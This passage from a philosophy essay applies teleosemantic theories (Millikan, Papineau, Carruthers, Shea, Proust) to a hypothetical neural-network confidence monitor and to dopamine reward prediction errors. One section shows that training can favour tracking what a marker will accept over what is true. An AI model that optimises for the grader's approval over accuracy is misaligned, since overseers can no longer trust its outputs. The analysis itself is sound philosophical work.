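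### Whether M only repeats R

When R holds "Canberra", releasing it succeeds if Canberra is the capital of Australia, which is what R already represents. The condition for success on this occasion therefore gives no reason to think that M is about R. M could have the same content as R, as a copy in a later layer would.

The obvious reply is to look at more than one occasion. Millikan uses a single rule to assign contents to a whole set of signals. For example, a beaver's slap at any place and time means danger at that place and time. M gives the same signal, and the gate responds in the same way, whether R holds "Canberra" or "Paris". The answer in R was true in all 600 successes, but no single fact about geography was common to them, so the rule for M has to mention R.

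An opponent can accept the rule and still deny that M has a meaning of its own. The gate receives M and R together, and perhaps they form one signal, in which M works like a firm tone of voice. Papineau distinguishes states that present something as the case, such as beliefs, from states that only entertain it, such as conjectures and imaginings. M might turn R from a conjecture into something like a belief. R with M would then mean that Canberra is the capital, and if this were false, the combination would be mistaken, because M, like a firm tone, wouldn't be true or false by itself.

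The consumer's response when M is off is some evidence against this. On the 400 questions where the network said "I don't know", it had retrieved nothing, so R contained no claim for M to repeat. Nothing about the outside world made "I don't know" the better output either, since another network asked the same question in the same world might have known the answer and done well to give it. The response was right because this network had no answer in R and could only have guessed. The opponent can answer that the gate is merely doing what it does by default when it gets no signal.

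A consumer that acts on R itself would give better evidence. Suppose that in another network M is sometimes off even though R holds an answer, and that some mechanism then discards R and retrieves again, or weakens the connections that produced R. These responses are useful only if something is wrong with R, and they could have been harmful if R had held a different answer while the world stayed the same. There is much stronger reason to think a signal is about R if it guides such responses than if it only opens a gate. The simple gate leaves largely open whether the signal means "R is accurate" or only sets a firm tone.

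### Right answers and answers marked right

The loss depends on the marks, which so far have agreed with the truth. Suppose instead that 30 of the 600 answer keys are wrong. The network learned from much the same sources as the people who wrote the keys, so R holds the same 30 false answers and the marker accepts them. M fires on all 600, and the total loss is still 400. A monitor that held back the 30 false answers would have had a higher loss, 430.

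The marker could also make the opposite mistake and reject R on those 30 questions when R holds the true answer. A monitor that fired on true answers would then lose 4 on each of them, bringing its total loss to 520, while one that fired only on answers the marker would accept would have a total loss of 430. In both versions, tracking the mark gives a lower loss than tracking the truth. If the gate's end is a low loss, Papineau's scheme appears to make M mean "the marker will accept R".

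One reply is that whatever explains most of the successes should determine the function. Artiga quotes Millikan's definition, which appeals to the "preponderant" explanation for the occasions when a mechanism performed its function. In the first version, 570 of the 600 successes, or 95%, happened because R was true and the key agreed. But acceptance by the marker explains all 600, so it isn't clear why the explanation with exceptions should determine the function.

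Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, offers a test for which details belong in such an explanation. Male hoverflies intercept passing females by turning through an angle that depends on how fast an image crosses the retina. Suppose no successful ancestor met an image moving at a certain range of speeds. The ordinary rule with an added exception, that the fly does nothing at those speeds, would then fit every past success equally well. But the exception did not help cause those successes, so following it is no part of the fly's function. Millikan compares it to the colour of a fur-lined coat, which does not help explain why the coat is warm.

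The result of this test depends on how far back the explanation goes. If it stops at the mark, truth looks incidental, since once the marker accepts an answer, its truth makes no further difference to the loss. If it also covers what produced the mark, truth is relevant because it helps to explain why the marker accepted 570 of the answers.

Papineau's idea of a specific function would favour the view that the signal represents an answer's being right, rather than its matching the key. The heart helps to supply the body with oxygen, but its specific function is to pump blood, because a shortage of oxygen may be due to the lungs. Similarly, Papineau thinks that the frog's prey-catching system has the job of catching insects, not nourishing the frog, because if the insects aren't digested, it is the stomach that has failed. One could say that the gate's job is to release right answers, and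 that when the key is wrong the marker is at fault.

The parallel is imperfect because an insect that the frog fails to digest does it no good, whereas the 30 false answers lowered the loss as much as true ones would have. The better comparison is a frog whose ancestors regularly caught and digested something other than insects. It would then be natural to say that the system was for catching food of either kind.

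Papineau discusses false beliefs that bring benefits. Suppose that most people overrate their social standing, and that this keeps them enterprising. Papineau argues that such a belief has two functions. It guides people towards what they want, which requires it to be true, and it boosts their self-esteem, which doesn't. Only the first function fixes its content. But people use their beliefs about status for many purposes, such as deciding whether to enter a popularity contest for the prize money, whereas the gate uses M for only one, so M has no separate function that requires truth.

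Millikan's rat example suggests another way to include truth in the account. A rat that falls ill soon after eating something will avoid that taste in future. This mechanism evolved because it kept rats away from poison. If a rat eats soap and then falls ill with an unrelated infection, it acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, even though soap may do it no harm. The mechanism still has the further purpose of avoiding poison, which the new habit fails to serve. Like the infection, wrong answer keys could teach the network to release certain false answers, while the training procedure kept its further purpose of producing true ones.

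The rat's mechanism has that further purpose because of what it did for the rat's ancestors. The training procedure's further purpose would most likely come from the people who set it up to get true answers. M's meaning would then depend partly on what its makers wanted, much as the oil lamp's does. If the loss alone gives M its function, M more plausibly represents the mark.

That may be why the kind of training matters so much in discussions of language models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that this process does not respond to falsehood as such, because only the probability of the words determines how the model changes. Developers often then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which the same paper argues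 can favour truthful answers. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) attributes a similar view to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who suggest that such feedback could give a model a function that involves the world and not just words.

Reynolds is more cautious, and predicts that feedback based on people's preferences should improve how well a model's answers suit the conversation before it makes them more responsive to the facts. If so, marks could diverge systematically from truth, and the argument that relies on most cases would weaken as the gap grew.

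Once people use the network, usually nobody marks its answers, so if M means "the marker will accept R", it is false almost every time it fires. A defender of the mark reading would have to say that M means "a marker like the one in training would accept R". This is possible, but the reading "R is accurate" needs no such adjustment.

### A second content from a second consumer

So far M has had one consumer. As part of a theory of consciousness, Carruthers's *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)* uses the idea that consumers fix content to explain how an existing state could acquire a second content. Suppose that a perceptual state represents a surface as red, and that systems for forming beliefs and planning actions can use it. If the perceiver then gains a mind-reading system, which can distinguish how things seem from how they are, Carruthers holds that the state represents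 both that the surface is red and that the perceiver is having an experience of red. The perceiver need not be thinking about the experience at the time, because the mind-reading system's ability to use the state this way is enough.

Carruthers uses an example from child development to defend the claim that a new consumer can change a state's content. On some psychologists' accounts, a two-year-old thinks of seeing as a kind of contact between a person and a thing, while a four-year-old understands that a person may see only some aspects of the thing or see it wrongly. The inner state that stands for "A sees B" may be the same in both children, but Carruthers argues that its content is richer in the older child because the system that uses it can draw more inferences from it. One could object that the thought means the same at both ages and the older child just knows more about seeing. Carruthers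 replies that developmental psychologists sort children's thoughts by what children can do with them, and that philosophers should follow the science. Withrington also appeals to scientific practice, but to argue that usefulness to the consumer cannot fix content by itself.

This theory makes a separate monitor unnecessary. R itself could mean both that Canberra is the capital and that the network has the answer "Canberra", if the right consumer had access to it. Carruthers is sceptical of inner scanners because they would have to detect physical activity in the brain and could hardly detect experiences as such. The same objection could be made to M, which may respond only to the strength of an activation. But the gate is not a mind-reading system, because it cannot distinguish how things are from how they seem. By Carruthers's standard, R would gain the second content only if some other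 part of the network could make that distinction.

### When the consumers disagree

A monitor in a large network could easily have several consumers. Suppose that M's signal goes to the gate, to a mechanism that makes the network write "I remember this one", and to a third that turns down activations that are too strong. The gate succeeds in releasing R if R is true, the second mechanism succeeds if R holds a retrieved answer, and the third succeeds if the activation is strong. When M fires at a strongly held "Sydney", the gate fails but the other two succeed. When it fires at a weakly held "Canberra", only the third fails.

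Papineau considers a similar question in reply to a story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski. The kimu are simple creatures whose only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu approach red things, so they climb the hills to look at the sunrise and escape the snorf. If the inner state behind this behaviour has only ever helped them avoid snorf, Papineau accepts that it means something like "no snorf here". If the state guides many behaviours with different ends, he takes its content to be the condition that secures all of those ends, which might well be "red".

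The ends of all three consumers of M are met if R strongly holds a true answer. But this condition is stricter than any one consumer needs. It would make M false for the weakly held "Canberra", although the gate released a right answer there. The alternative is to give M a separate content for each consumer. Carruthers's example shows that this need not be incoherent, because under odd lighting a state can be wrong that a surface is red and right that it seems red. With separate contents, whether M was correct when it fired at "Sydney" would depend on the consumer.

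The two kinds of consumer theory also disagree about consumers added after training. Suppose engineers connect M in a trained network to a display that shows users how confident the network is. Carruthers thinks that content probably depends on the inferences a system can draw from a state, whether or not evolution selected them. If the display counts as such a consumer, M's content could change as soon as the engineers connect it. For Papineau and Millikan, the connection alone does not change M's content, because no process has yet selected M for its effect on the display. Further training that kept M because the display was useful would give M a new function.

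## The dispute over reward prediction errors: content or vehicle

M's gate releases R or holds it back but never changes it, so M may not be about R at all. The brain has a signal that is more plausibly about another representation. Some midbrain cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger, and their firing varies with the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Other parts of the brain use this signal, the reward prediction error, to correct the expectation.

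Shea (2012) argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that the reward prediction error signal represents something about the content of the expectation. Joëlle Proust holds that brains usually evaluate their own activity from features of the vehicle instead, such as how quickly an answer comes.

### The learning rule

Suppose that a rat presses a lever for food. V is its estimate of how much food a press yields on average, and r is the amount it gets this time. The prediction error, δ (delta), is

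δ = r − V,

and the rat then moves its estimate by a fraction α of the error:

new V = V + αδ.

If V is 4, r is 1 and α is 0.1, then δ is −3 and V falls to 3.7. If the next press also yields 1, δ is −2.7 and V falls to 3.43. The gap between V and r shrinks by a tenth each time, so after ten such presses V is about 2.

Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, set out the simplified model that Shea uses. Each act has its own V, an estimate of its expected payoff. The animal chooses acts in proportion to these estimates, so a lower V for pressing the lever makes the rat press less often. The system has only these estimates and no component that represents why the lever yields food.

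Computer scientists devised rules of this kind without meaning to describe brains. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post that takes its title from Shea's paper, describes the recordings that linked the rules to the brain. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that had learned to expect a reward, such as a squirt of juice, about a second after a light or sound. The cells fired in a burst at the cue and did not respond to the juice that followed. Juice that came without the cue also set off a burst. When the cue came without the juice, the cells' firing dropped below its usual level at the moment the juice was due.

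The burst at the cue requires a fuller version of the rule, called temporal difference learning, which also counts changes in what the animal expects. Leaving out a discount for delay, δ = r + V(after) − V(before), where the two Vs are the rewards that the animal expects just after and just before an event. The rule gives the pattern in the recordings if the juice is worth 4:

| Event | r | V(after) | V(before) | δ | Firing |
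|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without a cue | 4 | 0 | 0 | +4 | burst |
| Cue | 0 | 4 | 0 | +4 | burst |
| Juice after the cue | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | no change |
| No juice after the cue | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | drop |

### Shea's test and the two contents

A signal can be about a representation without being a metarepresentation. The blog post illustrates this with a price tag. Saying that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag is a remark about its form, while saying that the price is lower than last week's is about its content. By Shea's test, a signal is a metarepresentation if the content of another representation figures in its correctness condition. A signal that was correct whenever the cells carrying V fired above a certain rate would fail this test, although it would be about V. Shea treats the test as sufficient, so a signal that fails it might still qualify in some other way.

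On Shea's account, δ passes the test. Like Millikan's simple signals, it has both descriptive and directive content. The descriptive content is that the current feedback differs by a certain amount from the reward that V represents, and the directive content is to revise V up or down in proportion. When the rat expects 4 and gets 1, a signal of −3 is correct, and its directive content is to lower V.

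A nonzero δ does not by itself show that V was wrong. Suppose the lever yields 0, 1 or 2 units equally often and V is exactly right at 1. Then δ is −1, 0 or +1, although V is never wrong. The blog post therefore overstates the descriptive content when it also describes it as whether the expectation was correct, too low or too high. Shea's own wording avoids the problem, because V represents an average and the feedback is a single payment, so they can differ when both are accurate. An error in V appears only over many presses, when δ fails to average out to zero.

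The content of V matters, not just the fact that something in the brain changes. Lowering V by a tenth of the gap is useful because V represents the food that a press yields and guides how often the rat presses. The same change to a pattern that represented the time of day would not help the rat. Shea doesn't require the animal to have a concept of expectation or error. Researchers have found reward prediction errors in humans, other primates, rodents and perhaps insects, so if Shea is right, metarepresentation is much more common than people usually think.

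### Whether the signal is only about rewards

Shea discusses ways of deflating this conclusion. The most obvious is to say that the signal is only about rewards. The recordings rule out the crudest version, in which a burst means "juice" and a drop means "no juice", because a monkey gets no juice at most moments, yet its dopamine cells do not keep dropping below their usual rate.

A better version takes a drop to mean that the reward is smaller than the act usually yields. This content concerns only the world, but the reading gives the wrong result when V is inaccurate. Suppose the lever yields 1 on average, V is 4, and this press yields 2. Then δ is −2 and V falls to 3.8, which is closer to the true average. Yet 2 is more than the lever usually yields, so on this reading the signal is false even though the rat uses it to improve its estimate.

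The opponent can instead claim that the signal is about what the rat has received in the past. The rule makes V a weighted average of past rewards, with weights of 0.1 for the latest, 0.09 for the one before, 0.081 for the one before that, and so on. "Less than V represents" and "less than the weighted average of past rewards" therefore tend to agree once the rat has pressed many times, but they can differ if something disturbs V directly. Suppose the past average is 4 but an injury reduces V to 2. A reward of 3 then gives a δ of +1, which raises V to 2.1. The signal is false on the historical reading, because the reward is below the past average, but raising V is the right correction. Every animal also starts with some V before its first reward, and δ is already useful then, although there is no past average for the signal to be about.

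Shea described the link between dopamine and reward prediction error as "as strong a scientific consensus as a philosopher could possibly hope for". But Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman have since cited several lines of evidence that dopamine also reflects errors in predicting sensory events unrelated to reward, and proposed a theory in which the signal covers both kinds of error. This evidence counts against the view that the signal concerns only rewards. It also makes Shea's version incomplete, because V would be only one of the representations the signal is about.

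Shea also discusses Carruthers, who keeps such signals first-order in a different way. Proust reports that Carruthers and Ritchie argued in 2012 that what looks like metacognition in animals (the monitoring and control of their own thinking) is only control by appetite. On this view, an animal that seems unsure is just less drawn to an action. One could treat δ in the same way, as a disappointment that makes the lever less attractive. This captures the directive content but leaves out the size of the disappointment, which depends on what the rat expected. Shea's test is compatible with the disappointment being a feeling and with the animal being unable to think about it. In a later paper, Shea lists Carruthers among those who accept that a metarepresentation need not involve concepts.

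Figdor, in contrast, denies that δ is a representation of any kind. *Shannon + Friston = Content* argues that prediction errors are evaluations, which are about things but have a different function and different standards from representations. Figdor builds on Brian Skyrms's proposal that the content of a signal is how it changes probabilities. If two states of the world were equally likely and a signal raised one to 0.9 and lowered the other to 0.1, those changes would be its content. Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver wants to know how the world probably is, not how much the probabilities have moved.

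The rat's signal has the form that Figdor describes. A δ of −3 is the same whether the rat expected 4 and got 1 or expected 10 and got 7, so it doesn't indicate how much food the lever gives. But its size can still be wrong. If the rat expected 4 and got 1, and noise in the cells made the signal −5, V would fall too far. Calling δ an evaluation doesn't remove this kind of error, and Shea's descriptive content explains what the error is.

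### Whether the signal is only about firing rates

The other way to deflate Shea's claim is to say that δ registers a relation between vehicles. The brain can access the content of V only through the cells that carry it, so perhaps the signal represents only that one group of cells is firing faster than another.

Suppose that each unit of expected food adds 10 spikes a second to one group of cells, and each unit of food received adds 5 to another. When the rat expects 4 units and gets 4, the groups fire at 40 and 20. A signal that compared these rates directly would show a false shortfall, and V would fall from 4 to 2, where both groups fire at 20. To be useful, the signal has to double the second rate before comparing it with the first. The opponent can say that the signal represents the difference after doubling, which is still a fact about firing rates. But the doubling helps only because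 the two rates stand for amounts of food on different scales.

*Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* argues that mechanisms can check vehicles against each other and still bear on content. It compares them to procedures for proving theorems, which manipulate symbols by their form yet show which statements are true, because the symbols' form and their truth are systematically related. So the fact that a mechanism works on vehicles, as every physical mechanism does, doesn't settle the dispute in favour of a vehicle reading.

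### Prediction errors throughout the brain

Pain and Mann extend Shea's argument to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain consists of many models arranged in levels. Each model predicts the activity of the level below, and the lower level sends back the difference between the prediction and what it received. The higher model uses this error to improve its later predictions. If you wake in the dark and mistake a pile of clothes for an intruder, turning on the light produces errors that the intruder hypothesis can't explain, so the brain replaces it with the hypothesis of an untidy chair.

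Pain and Mann apply Millikan's consumer theory to these signals. The lower model produces the error signal and the higher model consumes it. The higher model's function is to reduce error in the long run, and adjusting itself to the signal helps it do this. Explaining why the adjustment helps requires mentioning how far the prediction differed from the input, so the signal represents that the prediction was off by a certain amount. Since this concerns the content of the prediction, Pain and Mann count the signal as a metarepresentation.

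They acknowledge two differences from the dopamine case. First, Shea's argument is about signals that neuroscientists have found, whereas their own holds only if the brain has the hierarchy that the theory describes. Second, a model in the hierarchy covers many causal relations, not just one expected reward, so the error signal is about the particular prediction, not the model that produced it.

One objection to both accounts is that a metarepresentation seems to need an existing first-order representation, but in this case the first-order representation depends on the error signal. Pain and Mann reply that the error signal keeps a representation accurate without giving it its content. On their view, a model gets its content by resembling the structure of what it represents, and innate settings may provide a loose resemblance at first. Buckner bases attributions of content on an agent's ability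 to detect its own mistakes by assessing prediction errors. Anyone who accepts that view can't separate having content from correcting it so easily, and would need another answer to the objection.

The extension is also less convincing than the dopamine case because, in predictive processing, the brain can remove an error by changing the world instead of the prediction. A rat about to press a lever predicts the sensations of a pressed lever, and this prediction is false until the rat moves and makes it true. The error is the same size whether the rat should revise its prediction or act on it, so its descriptive content is unaffected, but its directive content is no longer simply to correct a representation.

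Pain and Mann are not quite consistent about the descriptive content either. In their account of the intruder, they give the predictions and the prediction errors the same content, that there is a sinister figure. That content is about the room, so an error signal that had it would not be a metarepresentation. The example works only if the error signal has the content they describe in their general account, that the input differed from what the intruder hypothesis predicted.

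### Proust's vehicle theory

Proust (2016), in *How does metacognition work?*, rejects two familiar explanations of feelings such as being sure that one knows a name one can't yet recall: that the person looks directly at the content of the memory, and that she infers it from her sensations and beliefs. On the vehicle theory, the search for the name has features of its own, such as the effort it takes, and the brain uses these to predict whether the search will succeed. It evaluates the content only indirectly, through the process that carries it.

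The evidence for this is mostly that the feelings follow such features even when the features mislead. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people can have a strong feeling of knowing when the fragments that come to mind are wrong. Psychologists have proposed several cues that could produce the feeling, including how easily information comes to mind, how much effort the search takes and how familiar the question is. Proust also cites recordings from single cells in rats making perceptual decisions. The rats' estimates of their own uncertainty depended on how soon the cells began to fire, how strongly they fired and how coherent their activity was. These cues were unrelated to information about the stimulus or to recent rewards.

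*The Phenomenology of Remembering Is an Epistemic Feeling* describes an experiment in which people studied a list of words, then saw them mixed with new ones. They judged the studied words to be old more often than the new ones, and also pleasant more often. Earlier exposure had made the studied words easier to process, and this ease apparently produced a sense of pastness or of pleasantness depending on which question the experimenters asked. This would be hard to explain if the feeling came from the content of a memory.

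Proust does not conclude that the feelings are useless or arbitrary, because the brain tracks how well its cues have predicted success and adjusts its thresholds accordingly. But Proust (2019) reserves "metarepresentation" for a representation that is about another representation's meaning. In *Metacognition and metarepresentation*, Proust (2007) argues that the two capacities also work differently. Metarepresentations can be nested without limit, as when someone thinks that she believes that she remembers, and they can combine with any other thought in reasoning. Feelings of knowing do neither, and they come from engaging in the activity they evaluate.

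In *Metacognitive Feelings*, Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024) propose that bodily changes are cues to how quickly a mental process will reduce its prediction errors, and that whether a feeling is positive or negative depends on the rate the brain expects. A feeling of confidence would then be about how a process is going, rather than about the content of any one state in it or merely the strength of that state's vehicle.

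### What separates the two sides

Shea accepts most of this evidence. *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* argues that a feeling of reliability accompanies steps in reasoning, and that fluency, the ease with which a step comes, contributes strongly to that feeling. Suppose cards with green tops have red bottoms and cards with blue tops have yellow bottoms. Someone who knows this and sees a green top can easily conclude that the bottom is red. It usually takes more effort to see a bottom that isn't yellow and conclude that the top isn't blue. Both inferences are valid, but Shea expects the easier one to feel more reliable.

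Even so, Shea thinks the feeling represents that the step is reliable, meaning that its conclusion is likely to be correct if its premises are. The reason is that the feeling affects whether people accept a conclusion, look for more information or stop to think, and these responses make sense because fluency tends to go with reliability, though the correlation need not be close. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer that comes easily is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. The feeling is correct here if it represents ease, but incorrect if it represents reliability.

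Part of the disagreement is over the word "metarepresentation". *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* distinguishes representing a representation from representing it as a representation. Proust's examples of metarepresentation, such as "I have this memory state", are of the second, more demanding kind, unlike Shea's unstructured signals. Proust also says that the function of this monitoring is to predict whether a mental activity will succeed. For a memory search, success means retrieving something true, so a signal with that function might pass Shea's test. Proust could answer that a prediction of success need not represent any content, just as an engineer can tell from a machine's noise that it is about to fail without knowing what it makes.

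A more substantial difference between the dopamine signal and the feelings is that V's content is one of the inputs used to calculate δ. If the rat's V changes from 4 to 5 and it still gets 1, δ changes from −3 to −4. A feeling based on fluency would stay the same if a wrong name replaced the right one and came just as easily. Shea's argument is therefore much stronger for reward prediction errors. Proust's evidence is about a different type of signal, so Proust could be right about feelings of knowing while Shea is right about dopamine.

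To test whether the feelings depend only on fluency, experimenters could make right and wrong answers equally fluent. If the feelings still distinguished them, something besides fluency would have to explain it. Shea reports findings that people feel more confident in a conclusion when it follows validly, and that they seem to register a conflict between an intuitive answer and a logical rule. But practice also makes valid steps easier, so these results don't separate validity from fluency.

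Experimenters could also make fluency a sign of error and give people feedback. If the feeling came to follow accuracy, this would favour the view that its function is to represent accuracy. If people kept the feeling but learned to ignore it, it would seem to track fluency rather than accuracy. Shea's example of students who learn to distrust the obvious answer in a multiple-choice test fits this second outcome. But students who study logic come to find some invalid steps less natural, and Shea thinks it very likely that their feelings of reliability change too.

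### What carries over to the monitor

Shea and Proust write about people and animals, so applying their arguments to M is an extension, and very little of the argument about dopamine applies to M. The rat computes δ by comparing a reward with its expectation, but M has nothing to compare with R. M's signal is the same whichever answer R holds, and no consumer uses it to revise R. There was something like δ during training, when the loss compared the network's answers with the key and the training procedure used the result to change the connections. But that error signal belonged to the training procedure, which adjusted M among other things.

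The later argument about feelings fits M better. A feeling of reliability makes people rely on a conclusion or hold back, without correcting anything, and M does the same to R. If training kept M because strong activation went with true answers, Shea's reasoning suggests that M represents something about reliability rather than strength. Proust describes the same mechanism, with activation strength as the cue and training as the calibration, but does not claim that M represents R's content.

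Shea distinguishes a feeling of rightness, which attaches to a conclusion, from a feeling of reliability, which attaches to the step that led to it. This helps to explain the weaker reading of M, on which M means only that R is probably accurate. M might likewise represent that this answer is right, in which case its firing at "Sydney" is an error, or that this way of retrieving answers is reliable, in which case the firing need not be an error. The gate's role does little to settle which, because the gate has to decide about one answer at a time but can only do so by a general rule.

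Proust's account counts somewhat against the reading on which M represents a common name. When a reader asked whether seeing that it is dark counts as monitoring one's own vision, Proust cited a condition from the psychologist Robert Hampton that the information controlling the behaviour should not be present in the stimulus. Someone can learn to switch on a light whenever it is dark without assessing how well they can see. By this standard, a component that responds to famous names in the question is not monitoring the network, even if its signal predicts well whether the network will answer correctly. If M responds to the activation that carries R, it meets the condition.

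*Predictive metacognition* proposes a framework for self-monitoring in language models based on the brain's use of prediction errors. To resemble the dopamine case, such a monitor would need something to check answers against and a way to change them. Suppose that a network retrieves "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, finds "Canberra" in a reference work, and produces a signal that weakens the connections behind "Sydney" in proportion to how strongly it held that answer. The signal would depend on what R represented, and the correction would help only because R represented the wrong city. Shea's argument would then apply to the network almost as it does to the rat.

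## Whether training can settle on one content, and the view that it need not

Every theory so far bases M's content on the reasons why training kept M. This approach assumes that training is a kind of selection and that those reasons determine a single content, even though R was strong, true and about a common name on all 600 questions where M fired.

### Learning as a kind of selection

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, treats learning from feedback as a source of functions because, like evolution, it explains what a system does now by what doing it led to before. For example, someone in an experiment may press a key whenever a certain picture appears because pressing it has earned points, even if the points do not help the person survive. Shea even gives a function to a rat's habit of pressing a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its own brain, although the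 habit does not help the rat survive. Network training fits this pattern, since the effect of earlier answers on the loss explains why the network now answers when M fires.

The assumption has drawbacks, because training differs from natural selection. Natural selection works on a population, in which animals with a trait leave more offspring than rivals without it. Training changes a single network in small steps and never compares it with a rival that lacks M. So to say that training kept M because M lowered the loss is to summarise thousands of adjustments, none of which was a choice between having M and not having it.

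A network also has less history than an animal that could settle what its states represent. Shea holds that when an infant learns to recognise someone's face, the new ability can have the function of tracking that person even if no reward played a part. The function comes from evolution, which plausibly gave infants a mechanism for tracking people by their faces. M has no such background, except perhaps in the aims of its makers, so if the feedback doesn't distinguish two contents, there may be nothing else that does.

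### Why coinciding features give the same updates

Training usually works by gradient steps, each of which changes every connection in proportion to how much the loss would fall if that connection changed slightly. This requires a signal that varies smoothly, so let m be a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance of the network releasing R. If releasing R would cost ℓ, the expected loss on a question is

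L = m × ℓ + (1 − m) × 1,

and the slope of L with respect to m is ℓ − 1. This is −1 when R is right and +3 when R is wrong. A right answer therefore pushes m up, and a wrong one pushes it down three times as hard. The change in one of M's connections, w, is

change in w = −η × (ℓ − 1) × (slope of m with respect to w),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The last factor depends on the activity reaching M and on M's current connections.

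No term in this formula stands for what M is about. We can describe the 600 questions as those with strong answers or as those with true answers without changing any number in the calculation. If two features coincide on every training question, both descriptions fit the same series of updates.

The argument applies only to two descriptions of the same monitor. A monitor connected to the units that detect common names would be updated differently from one connected to the units that carry R, because different activity reaches it, even if both ended with the same loss. Training therefore settles what M responds to, but it leaves open which of the facts that accompanied this response, if any, M has the function of indicating.

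Fodor raised an objection of the same form, that selection cannot separate "fly" from "small dark moving thing" where the two always coincide. He also proposed disjunctive contents, such as "fly or pellet", even for frogs whose ancestors never met a pellet. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, points out that "mosquito or flying pig" would have served an insect-eater just as well. Artiga credits the philosopher Kim Sterelny with the view that telling natural properties from contrived ones is a general problem, which a theory of content need not solve.

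Contrived candidates for M's content, such as "R is true and training is still under way, or R is false and training has ended", also fit every training question. A theorist may reject these as unnatural, but that reply doesn't help choose between truth and strength, because both are ordinary properties.

### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober drew a distinction that many defenders of teleosemantics have used against Fodor. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains it with Sober's example of a toy. The toy has three levels separated by layers with holes in them, and the holes in the lower layer are smaller. The small balls are all red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. After some shaking, the red balls are at the bottom. There has been selection of red balls and of small balls, but selection for smallness only,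 because size rather than colour explains why those balls fell through. A small blue ball would have reached the bottom too.

Defenders of teleosemantics apply the same kind of test to the frog. If small dark things had not been flies, frogs would not have evolved to detect them, and if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles. They conclude that the frog's signal represents flies. By parallel reasoning, M represents truth, because training would not have kept a detector of strong activation if answers with strong activation had been false, and would have produced a detector of weak activation if true answers had come with weak activation.

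The philosophers Goode and Griffiths replied that this reasoning proves too much. If flies had not helped frogs to survive and reproduce, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did, so by the same test the frog's signal means "something that increases fitness". Artiga notes that every signal in nature would then have this meaning. Likewise, M would mean "answering now will lower the loss", and every component of the network would have a content of that kind. Goode and Griffiths conclude that the test works only between rival properties at the same level of explanation. It can't be used to choose between red and coloured, for example, because being red is one way of being coloured. They then let the content depend on the kind of explanation a biologist wants.

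Artiga rejects this diagnosis because nothing can be red without being coloured, but something can be a fly without being nutritious. The test fails for a different reason. In Sober's toy, one changes only the ball and keeps the result to be explained the same. In the argument about the frog, one changes the prey and also imagines a different detector. The cases also differ because only one of the toy's properties caused the result, whereas the frog's ancestors benefited because their prey was small, dark, a fly and nutritious. Artiga adds that the imagined cases depend on facts that seem irrelevant to what frogs represent now. For example, whether frogs would have switched to other prey if flies had lacked a certain protein depends on how fast or poisonous the other prey was.

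The same is true of M. If true answers had been weak, training might have produced a detector of weak activation or settled on never answering, depending on the starting connections and the step size. It would be odd if the meaning of M's signal depended on the starting connections or the step size.

Sober's own test, with M left as it is, rules out the common name and leaves strength and truth as candidates. Suppose that M responds to the strength of the activation that carries R. If the name in the question had been obscure but R had still been strong and true, M would have fired and saved 1, so the common name contributed only by helping the network retrieve R. If R had been strong but false, M would have fired and lost 3, and if R had been true but weak, M would have stayed off and saved nothing. The saving therefore depended on both strength and truth. The test can't compare truth with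 the state reading, because R can't be true without holding an answer, just as a ball can't be red without being coloured.

### Fifty false answers

M can be well worth keeping even when strength and truth no longer coincide in training. Suppose that 50 of the 600 retrieved answers are false, although they are strong and about common names, and that the marker correctly rejects them. If M still fires on all 600, the penalty is 200 for the 50 false answers and 400 for the 400 questions that the network declines, or 600 in total. That is worse than the 450 for a monitor that fired only on the 550 true answers, but much better than the 1,000 for never answering.

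Did training keep M for tracking truth or for tracking strength? All of M's benefit came from true answers. Compared with never answering, the 550 true answers gave a benefit of 550 and the 50 false ones reduced it by 150, leaving 400. But M responds only to strength, and it fired on the false answers just as it did on the true ones. If M represents truth, it was wrong 50 times in training even though nothing in it had broken. Bergman reports a similar complaint from Neander, who thinks it strange to call the frog mistaken when its visual system is working exactly as it evolved to.

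The totals can't decide the matter, because they are the same whichever content we assign. Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* proves this for a simple case. A creature grabs anything orange and round nearby, and most of these things are peaches. Its detector can be described as a very accurate sign of orange round things, which are fairly good for the creature on average, or as a less accurate sign of peaches, which are better for it. The detector's contribution to fitness is the same on both descriptions. The table gives the same calculation for M, with savings per question measured against never answering.

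| M described as a sign of | M on when it is present | Average saving | M on when it is absent | Average saving | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong activation | 600 of 600 | 0.67 | 0 of 400 | none | 400 |
| a true answer | 550 of 550 | 1 | 50 of 450 | −3 | 400 |

The two rows divide the same 600 firings differently, so they must have the same total. The 50 false answers distinguish M from a monitor that fires only on true answers, because the two monitors' losses differ by 150, but they don't distinguish two descriptions of M.

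The difference of 150 could still matter if it changed M. Suppose that when the network retrieves a false answer, such as "Sydney", a second answer, such as "Canberra", is usually weakly active as well. Training can then teach M to stay off whenever a second answer is active, which would bring the loss down from 600 towards 450. Bergman describes a similar case, in which a frog learns not to snap when it has just heard the pop of an air gun. It is more natural to say that the frog's signal meant something like "fly" all along and that the frog has become better at recognising flies. If the signal had meant "small dark moving thing", learning would have made the frog's reports worse, because it would now fail to report some small dark moving things. By the same reasoning, M was about accuracy all along.

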